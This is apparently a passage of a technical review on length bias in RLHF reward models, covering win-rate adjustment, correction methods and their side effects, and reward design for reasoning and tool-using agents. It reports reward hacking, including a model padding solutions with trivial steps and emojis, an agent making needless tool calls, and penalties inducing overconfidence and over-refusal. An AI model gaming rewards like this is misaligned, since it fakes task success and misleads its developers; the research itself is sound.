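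With this adjustment, the baseline model's win rates under the two instructions were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 ($p = 0.07$). This increase suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than people did. It doesn't show that people's preference for length is justified, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may attend to surface features.

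The method assumes that equal length is the right comparison, that the formula captures how length affects the judge, and that nothing left out of the formula affects both length and preference. Detail could easily affect both. If a model wins with its longer answers because they are more detailed, the fit attributes those wins to $\phi$, and the adjustment removes them.

Dubois and colleagues showed a related weakness by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. They kept intact only the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The fit attributed the losses to short length, so adjusting for length raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A constraint on $\phi$ lowered this to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

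*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the adjustment also requires each model to produce some long and some short answers, a condition statisticians call positivity. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes long answers, its adjusted win rate relies on the assumed formula because there are no short answers to use. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a case in which changing only the length a model was told to write moved its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent.

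*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports its length adjustment more cautiously. The researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to clinical cases, and both models' scores rose with length. They note that the instruction changes content as well as length, so the slope of score against length measures the combined effect. They applied this slope to ten models and present the result as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length.

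Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Their method needs no formula for the length effect, but it favours whichever answer fits more content into the same length. Neither their method nor the regression gives a model credit for choosing an appropriate length, which is part of answering well.

### What preference data leave open

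People's comparisons can't settle which part of the length effect is legitimate. Suppose a researcher has unlimited comparisons and fits the score $R$ perfectly. For any function $h$ of length,

$$R = q + g = (q + h) + (g - h),$$

so the same score fits many divisions between quality and length. If people choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, they may value the extra explanation or may just take length as a sign of effort. Both motives can produce exactly the same choices.

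Here the comparisons can determine the reward completely without showing which part of it to keep. This differs from the undetermined offset in control tasks, where the comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Wang and colleagues similarly class such biases as errors that more data can't reduce. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a finer division requires experiments that change one feature at a time, trusted labels of quality, or stronger assumptions.

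Experiments can settle part of the question. A researcher can pad an answer without adding information and see whether people still prefer it, or ask experts to check whether the longer answers contain more correct statements. But the value of a correct explanation also depends on the reader. A student may need three sentences of explanation that an engineer who wanted a single number has to read past.

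## Corrections for length bias and their side effects

Most corrections for length bias apply one rule to every prompt: a response should not score higher on average just for being longer. They use a single rule because developers can't ask every reader how much explanation they want. Some methods subtract from the finished score. Others change how the reward model learns or alter its internal activity during scoring.

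### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction charges a fixed price $k$ for each token:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - k\,|y|.$$

If the length bias is linear, with a slope of $\alpha$ per token, a penalty of $k = \alpha$ per token removes it exactly, and a larger $k$ reverses it. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $k = 0.01$, 200 extra tokens lower a response's score by 1 point instead of raising it by 1. The right penalty also depends on the range of the scores, which differs between reward models. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty of 0.001 per character to eight strongly biased reward models. It did not help one of them and made another worse at judging language models.

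A length penalty can also leave a language model terser than it was before training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO on its own responses, ranked by a small reward model called GRM. Without a penalty, the average response grew from 1,968 to 2,193 characters. With a penalty of 0.001 per character, it shrank to 1,571. The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent. Both win rates come from the same GPT-4 judgements, so whether the penalty helped depends on how much of GPT-4's preference for longer answers is justified.

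Huang and colleagues propose estimating the effect of length from the scores instead of guessing a price. They collect the scores and lengths of many responses. At each length, they fit a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. They then repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. Joining up the fitted values gives a curve $\hat r(|y|)$, which they subtract:

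$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \hat r(|y|).$$

This calibration needs no retraining and handles 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average size of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a length penalty, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of paired responses, by 3.11 points on average.

The method assumes that long and short responses in the data are equally good on average. Where longer responses are better, it removes reward they deserve.

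### Training a reward model to ignore length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, $R_Q$ for quality and $R_L$ for length. The two outputs together have to predict people's choices, while extra terms in the loss push length into $R_L$ and out of $R_Q$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta R_Q + \Delta R_L\big) \;+\; \big|\rho(R_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(R_L, |y|) \;+\; \big|w_Q \cdot w_L\big|.$$

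Here $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The last term keeps the two outputs' weight vectors, $w_Q$ and $w_L$, at right angles, so they draw on different features. After training the reward model, the developer discards $R_L$ and trains the language model on $R_Q$ alone.

The correlation between $R_Q$ and length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 69.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy fell from 86.8 to 82.4 per cent where people had preferred the longer response and rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent where they had preferred the shorter one.

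Since people chose the longer response in 66 per cent of these comparisons, the figures imply that the corrected model still picks the longer response about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary model. This can happen even when the correlation is near zero, because each training batch mixes different prompts and so the loss never directly targets the correlation within a prompt.

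GPT-4 and a small panel of students nevertheless judged language models trained on $R_Q$ to be better than others with the same average response length. Bu and colleagues later reimplemented the method and found no advantage over standard training: it won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 31 per cent. However, they compared models after equal amounts of training, not at equal response length.

The small network $f$ in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* lets the effect of length take any shape. It and the reward model have opposing goals:

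$$f \text{ maximises } \big|\rho(R, f(|y|))\big|, \qquad R \text{ minimises } L_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho(R, f(|y|))\big|,$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The function of length that correlates best with the scores is the average score at each length. If even that function has no correlation with them, the average score must be the same at every length, which is a stronger condition than ODIN's loss imposes. Because the learned curve flattens for longer responses, a fixed price per token that suits short ones would overcharge them. In all seven settings that the researchers tried, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate and shortened responses. Accuracy on people's preferences changed by less than a point.

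The causal regularisation of Wang, Zhao and colleagues asks for more still, because it compares the whole distribution of scores $P_m$ in each length bin $m$:

$$L_{\text{BT}} + \eta \sum_{m < m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method can also bin by other features. On film and business reviews, it made trained models classify sentiment more accurately and rely less on concepts that merely correlated with a positive or negative label. The more permissive version lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, though Lamparth and colleagues, who summarise these results, can't rule out that those runs failed.

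### Changing internal features at scoring time

A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and computes the score from that. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden state that represents length. They fed the reward model long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, averaged the hidden states of each group, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction $p$. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, removes whatever part of a hidden state lies along it:

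$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, $R = w \cdot h$, the corrected score is

$$R' = R - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

This method is a length penalty with two changes. The penalty is based on the response's length as the model represents it, $p \cdot h$, and the reward model's weights determine the coefficient, $w \cdot p$. The coefficient can therefore be negative, so the method suits models that have been overcorrected for length bias. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the older DeBERTa model, which gives long responses higher scores. It rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which gives padded solutions lower scores.

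Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues report that this is statistically no worse than before, within a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the measured loss is small. The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging and the effect of an answer's position. It did not work for agreement with the user, because Fein and colleagues could not make the reward model resist wrong suggestions without also making it resist right ones or losing something else.

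CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, works on individual neurons. The researchers took 500 examples and found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with length, and likewise for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. During scoring, they fix these neurons at their median values $m^*$, so a comparison of two responses becomes

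$$R(x, y_1;\, m^*) - R(x, y_2;\, m^*).$$

They compared CIRM with a length penalty and with local-regression calibration on RM-Bench, whose easy pairs give the better response the more elaborate style and whose hard pairs give it to the worse one. These are the accuracies for a reward model called FsfairX:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
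| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration left the reward model's overall accuracy unchanged but reversed its bias, so it did much better when the worse response had the more elaborate style. With GRM, calibration instead brought accuracy on easy and hard pairs close together, at 69.5 and 67.0 per cent.

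CIRM avoids the trade-off here mainly by changing very little. Its results after DPO are more encouraging. With GRM as the reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ordinary win rate rose from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5 to 41.9. But its responses did not get shorter, staying at about 2,200 characters. Gemma-2-9B's ordinary win rate with GRM, however, fell by about half a percentage point.

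### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can pass every test on fixed data and still shift training from the bias it removed to another one, because training acts on the language model's own responses. For example, reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedging takes extra words. A length penalty further discourages hedging, so shorter answers may also become overconfident.

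A correction's effects can be classified by comparing two language models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The comparison measures the change in average true reward, $\Delta J$, and the change $\Delta_j$ in the average of each spurious feature $j$ that the correction doesn't target.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
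|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A separate category covers corrections whose class depends on the data the developer used to build them. For instance, a length correction fitted to human judgements might succeed where one fitted to a language model's judgements overcorrects.

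### Four outcomes with identical scores

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed data can always tell these classes apart, even if it uses the true reward. Their proof is a small example. Each response consists of three numbers: its length $y_1$, another spurious feature $y_2$ and its quality $y_3$. The scores are

$$\text{original: } y_1 + y_2 + y_3, \qquad \text{corrected: } y_2 + y_3, \qquad \text{true: } y_3.$$

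In the fixed data, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed. In the starting language model's responses, they also have mean 0 and variance 1, but length has a correlation of $a$ with the other spurious feature and $b$ with quality.

The ideal trained policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{R/\lambda}$. With normal distributions and a score that is a plain sum, training just shifts the averages. Each feature's average moves by the sum of its covariances with the features in the score, divided by $\lambda$:

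$$\text{original score: } \bar y_2 = \frac{1+a}{\lambda},\;\; \bar y_3 = \frac{1+b}{\lambda}; \qquad \text{corrected score: } \bar y_2 = \bar y_3 = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The correction therefore changes the other spurious feature by $-a/\lambda$ and the true reward by $-b/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, four starting models give four different outcomes:

| $a$ | $b$ | Change in other spurious feature | Change in true reward | Class |
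|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model. Every row has the same fixed responses and the same three scores, so any benchmark built from them gives the same result four times.

The classification counts any change in another spurious feature, including a reduction. In the row for harmful substitution, the second bias gets weaker, although "substitution" suggests that it would get stronger. The problem is with the label rather than the proof, since setting $a = -0.5$ would make the second bias stronger and leave the rest of the argument intact.

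The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also applies only when the fixed data differ from the starting model's responses. If a researcher samples the data from the starting model and knows $\lambda$, they can estimate the effect of training by weighting each response by $e^{R/\lambda}$. This estimate is poor when training favours responses the starting model rarely writes.

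Scores on fixed data can still help predict the results of using a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from picking the best of several responses and 0.61 with results from PPO.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

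Afterwards they tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with free-form answers. On TriviaQA, each model also gave a probability that its answer was right. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 per 100 tokens | 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
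| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |

The larger penalty shortened responses without changing MMLU accuracy, but the model got far more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence. Its stated confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. None of these changes occurred in training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which optimization pressure moved from length to confidence.

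The loss of accuracy is clear, but the evidence that confidence replaced length is weaker. With the larger penalty, the gap between average confidence and average accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43. Falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and rising confidence for only 0.04. The researchers did not check whether the reward model was scoring these models higher for sounding confident. They suggest testing whether, among answers to the same prompt, stated confidence predicts the score once length is held fixed.

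The size of the penalty matters. Without one, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. The smaller penalty brought them back to roughly their original length, and its effect on accuracy could be due to chance. The larger penalty did clear harm, but it made responses considerably shorter than they were before training. These results come from only one combination of language model, reward model and prompts.

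The side effects of a length penalty are difficult to predict. Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty with PPO and found over-cautious refusals instead. A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned its answer when a user objected.

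### Retesting published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested calibration and mechanistic reward shaping on the five reward models from the earlier audit. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked its favourite before and after correction. On AlpacaEval, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length, but picking a favourite depends on the correlation within each prompt, which behaved differently:

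| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | After mechanistic shaping | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, mechanistic shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
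| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The length-controlled win rates compare each corrected model's choices with its uncorrected ones. After calibration, the within-prompt correlation with length was stronger for three of the five models, and all four newer models favoured shorter responses. Most of the pooled correlation seems to have come from differences between prompts, so subtracting the pooled curve removed too much within each prompt.

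On GSM8K's mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect on the newer models, shifting their choices towards longer solutions. This is probably because hard problems have long solutions and low scores, so the pooled curve slopes downwards and subtracting it favours longer solutions. The share of correct solutions among the AllenAI model's choices fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent, while the other four models' shares changed by less than a percentage point.

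Mechanistic shaping did better overall. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for every model on AlpacaEval and improved the choices of four models. Its length direction came from long and short responses to the same prompt, which gave it an advantage. Fein and Lamparth also worked on both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a rival one. They ran calibration at one standard strength, although its inventors made the strength adjustable. Even so, mechanistic shaping produced the worst result, 46.2 per cent for the AllenAI model.

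Huang and colleagues' own training results are harder to reconcile with the retest. They calibrated scores on about 300,000 responses, took the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained language models on those pairs by DPO. Length-controlled win rates were about 9.5 points higher for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points higher for Gemma-2-9B than with uncalibrated scores. They also chose these pairs within prompts, so a pooled correction doesn't always fail there. The results may differ because of the reward models. Those Huang and colleagues used had strong length biases, as DeBERTa does, and calibration reduced DeBERTa's within-prompt correlation in the retest as well. A reward model with little bias within prompts benefits less from a pooled correction and is easier to overcorrect.

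Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation:

- Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, by whatever measure stood in for it. In one case, Bu and colleagues had balanced the comparison data by length. The resulting language model won 25 per cent of comparisons against standard training and lost 45 per cent, and its responses had shrunk to 125 tokens from 198 before training.
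- Twelve, including ODIN and bias fitting, reported better trained models but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on the quality of a trained model's responses.

Calibration and mechanistic shaping are among the first five only because of the retest. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained models had become. The survey is therefore evidence of a gap in reporting more than of failure, and many of the twelve may well have succeeded.

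### Checking the trained model

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a correction on the responses it produces. A developer would use the corrected reward to pick the best of many responses, or for a short training run, and compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover at least answer quality, length, confidence and flattery. They recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the proof shows that the starting model alone can determine the outcome.

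They also advise reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings and accuracy figures unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A correction that shrinks the scores may therefore seem to prevent padding when it has only weakened training.

If the true reward falls after a length correction, the developer can retry with a fraction of the correction. If a smaller correction raises the true reward, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias, such as the detail that makes some long answers better.

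A second theorem states that measuring $\Delta J$ and every $\Delta_j$ is enough to identify the class. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measurements are difficult. Nobody has the true reward for open-ended answers, so a developer has to choose a proxy, and that choice can change the classification. The penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would have looked harmless if judged by MMLU alone. The list of spurious features is also never complete, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.

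## Rewards added up over reasoning steps

For mathematics and other multi-step tasks, developers can use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the finished response. The training program then adds up these scores, so a solution can earn a higher total reward just by having more steps.

Suppose a process reward model gives each step a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the step is correct. A solution with four good steps at 0.9 earns 3.6. The same solution padded with six trivial steps at 0.8 earns 8.4. The model correctly scored the trivial steps below the good ones, but the total still more than doubled. The scores contain a survival bonus because 0 means that a step is certainly wrong, rather than that writing it is no better than stopping.

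### A model that learned to pad

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. To label steps for the process reward model, they had another language model write eight continuations from each point in a solution, and counted a step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can easily pass this test, because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

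A correct final answer added 5 points to the reward and each step added its own score, so six empty steps at 0.9 earned more than solving the problem. The model learned to write many short steps. One solution opened with "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and by the end its steps were single words or emojis. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score raised the total, which reached 146.42.

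Before training, the model solved 24.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a standard test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. With the process rewards added, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the data.

Some obvious corrections did not fix the problem. Standardising the process rewards delayed the damage, but accuracy still fell from 29.7 per cent after two passes to 12.4 per cent after five. Gao and colleagues also built padded solutions by hand to see which scoring rules would favour them. A fixed penalty per step left many padded solutions ahead, which happens whenever a trivial step scores more than the penalty. Dividing the total by the length could also favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough, because repeating a high-scoring step raises the average when other steps score lower.

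### Clipped and difference-based rewards

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and replaces anything positive with zero:

$$r_k' = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

No step can then raise the total, so padding a solution with extra steps gains nothing. Scherer and colleagues treated their robot arm's rewards in nearly the same way. Clipping alone would favour solutions with very few steps, because each extra step risks lowering the total, but the reward for a correct answer counteracts this.

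The other repair, called Delta, rewards the difference between neighbouring scores. In a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r_k' = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

When the program adds these up, the later scores cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. The total is $r_1$ however many steps follow. The total from any later step $k$ except the last is $r_k$, so it still rises with that step's score but not with the number of steps after it.

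Accuracy on MATH was 30.3 per cent with clipping, 30.7 per cent with Delta and 31.4 per cent with both. These fixes stopped the collapse, but the process reward model then added less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. The gain was slightly larger, at 0.9 to 1.4 points, when the language model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

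Developers also use process reward models to choose the best of several finished solutions, and for that purpose they commonly judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the same rule to training. If $w$ is the weakest step of $n$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

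An extra step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. In practice, Cheng and colleagues keep the usual sum and multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

$$r_i' = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i.$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the weakest step. At their setting of $\tau = 0.1$, the four-step solution would earn 0.90 and the padded one 0.82. These are the totals under each rule, using the exact minimum and a clipping threshold of 0.85:

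| Rule | Four good steps | With six trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.60 | 8.40 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Clipping | 0 | −0.30 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weakest step | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that initially averaged 39.5 per cent on five benchmarks. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had dropped to around 30 per cent. With the weakest-step rule, the average rose to 49.3 per cent, about the same as the 48.3 per cent from training on correct answers alone. It rose to 53.3 per cent when they also supplied the right answers to a tenth of the problems.

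The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to many steps that carried one out. With summed rewards, the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Summing the rewards made this worse by crediting early steps with all the reward that came later, but the collapse also depended on which steps scored well. The result is therefore good evidence against summing process rewards, but not specifically evidence of padding.

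The weakest-step rule fails in a different way. Around training step 270, the model trained only on process rewards began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or no reply. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which processes text from left to right and so has no information about whether more steps will follow. The rule probably contributes too, since a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

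Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, to make learning more stable. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average reward per step, $b$, at every step. A solution with total reward $R$ and $n$ steps then gets $R - nb$, so when $b$ is positive, more steps mean a lower result for the same $R$. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The researchers avoided this by spreading the baseline over tokens, using the maximum response length instead of the actual one.

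### How PPO can lengthen wrong answers

Responses can also grow when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In that case, the growth can come from how the training algorithm turns the reward into updates.

PPO gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. When an outcome differs from the estimate, PPO passes the difference back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$ for each token, often 0.95. Suppose the estimate barely changes until the final token, where the reward differs from it by $R$. A token $k$ places before the end then gets an advantage of $\lambda^k R$. The average over a response of $T$ tokens is

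$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k R = \frac{R\,(1-\lambda^T)}{T(1-\lambda)} \approx \frac{20R}{T}.$$

For a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$, this is −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.001 at 10,000. For a right answer, the value is positive and is larger for the shorter response. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result that allows for small changes in the estimate in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

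The theorem compares the size of the loss for long and short responses, but training makes the tokens of a wrong answer less likely rather than simply picking the response with the lower loss. The result implies that this reduction is smaller when the answer is long. The effect depends on dividing by $T$. Without that division, the total is about $20R$ for any long response.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned the same reward of −0.5. Responses still grew longer as the loss fell. On problems that the model could sometimes solve, responses got shorter as accuracy improved.

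They then used eight problems that the models could sometimes solve to shorten the reasoning of two existing models. Average length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions. On the three mathematics benchmarks, both models' accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

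### Dividing by response length in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$, which is positive if the response scored above the average of its group and negative if it scored below. It then averages over the response's tokens, so a response $y$ contributes

$$\frac{A}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

to the update, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The exact gradient of the expected reward has no $1/|y|$. With $A = -1$, each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 if it has 10,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this penalises long wrong answers too little and reinforces short right answers more than long ones. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although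 PPO's published objective doesn't contain it.

Fatemi and colleagues object that the sum also grows with length, so the denominator alone doesn't determine the outcome. That is true of the size of the update, but the division still shrinks a long response's influence relative to the exact gradient. The two groups agree on the direction of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds that training on incorrect responses is a major cause. It reports that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when it used incorrect responses as well as correct ones.

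Liu and colleagues created Dr. GRPO by removing the division by length and the division of the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses still got longer while the reward was rising, but grew less once the reward levelled off. Wrong answers on the benchmarks became substantially shorter, and accuracy held up. Part of the growth that developers had taken as a sign of better reasoning therefore came from the division by length.

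PPO and GRPO can have opposite effects on response length when a model never solves a problem. In GRPO, if every response in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model remains. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on their four unsolved problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because a short response has fewer tokens on which to drift.

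### Responses cut off at the length limit

Training programs limit the length of a response and cut off any response that reaches the limit, even though the model might have reached the right answer a few hundred tokens later. Treating the cut-off as a natural end and marking the response wrong penalises every step in it, including the sound ones.

*DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, so a cut-off response would normally count as wrong. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36 per cent. However, it also gives a model that can't solve a problem an incentive to keep writing until it is cut off, because only a wrong answer within the limit is penalised.

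The researchers also introduced a graded penalty that starts before the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and one that ends right at the limit gets 0. A correct answer slightly over the threshold keeps most of its reward, and the model gets a signal to finish before it reaches the limit. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 per cent when another technique was already in place. Like Dr. GRPO, *DAPO* stops averaging within each response, and instead gives every token in the group equal weight. This change added only one percentage point but made training more stable.

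Yang and colleagues describe other ways to control length. ThinkPrune deliberately gives zero reward to any response over the limit and tightens the limit in stages, so that the model learns to compress its reasoning. LCPO states a token budget in the prompt and penalises deviations from it. LEASH raises its penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they fall short. Scoring a cut-off response as a failure is reasonable if the same limit will apply when the model is deployed, because the user would get no answer, but it is a mistake if the limit exists only to save memory during training.

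### Rewards for the turns of tool-using agents

An agent that searches the web or runs code works in turns, often with one tool call in each. A reward given only at the end leaves most turns without feedback, so *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds a process score for each turn to the outcome reward. But agents control how many turns they take, so per-turn rewards can bring back the survival bonus.

*ASTRA* (2026) provides the clearest case of runaway growth in the number of turns. Its tasks consist of several sub-tasks, and it first rewarded recall, the share of sub-tasks the agent solved. The agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. This reward doesn't directly encourage calls, but extra calls carry no penalty and one of them might solve another sub-task. Rewarding precision instead, the number of sub-tasks solved per call, made the number of turns drop sharply.

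The final version combines recall $r$ and precision $p$ in the F1 score, $2pr/(p+r)$. Suppose a task has four sub-tasks. Solving three of them in three calls scores 0.86. Solving all four scores 0.89 if it takes five calls, but only 0.57 if it takes ten. Finishing the task therefore raises the agent's score if it wastes one call, but lowers it if it wastes six.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports a failure closer to the padded mathematics solutions. One version of its process reward was based only on whether a call suited the agent's goal, ignoring what the call returned. Late in training, this reward rose sharply while the reward for correct answers collapsed, which the researchers interpret as the agent making calls for their own sake. Versions that also included the value of the information obtained remained stable.

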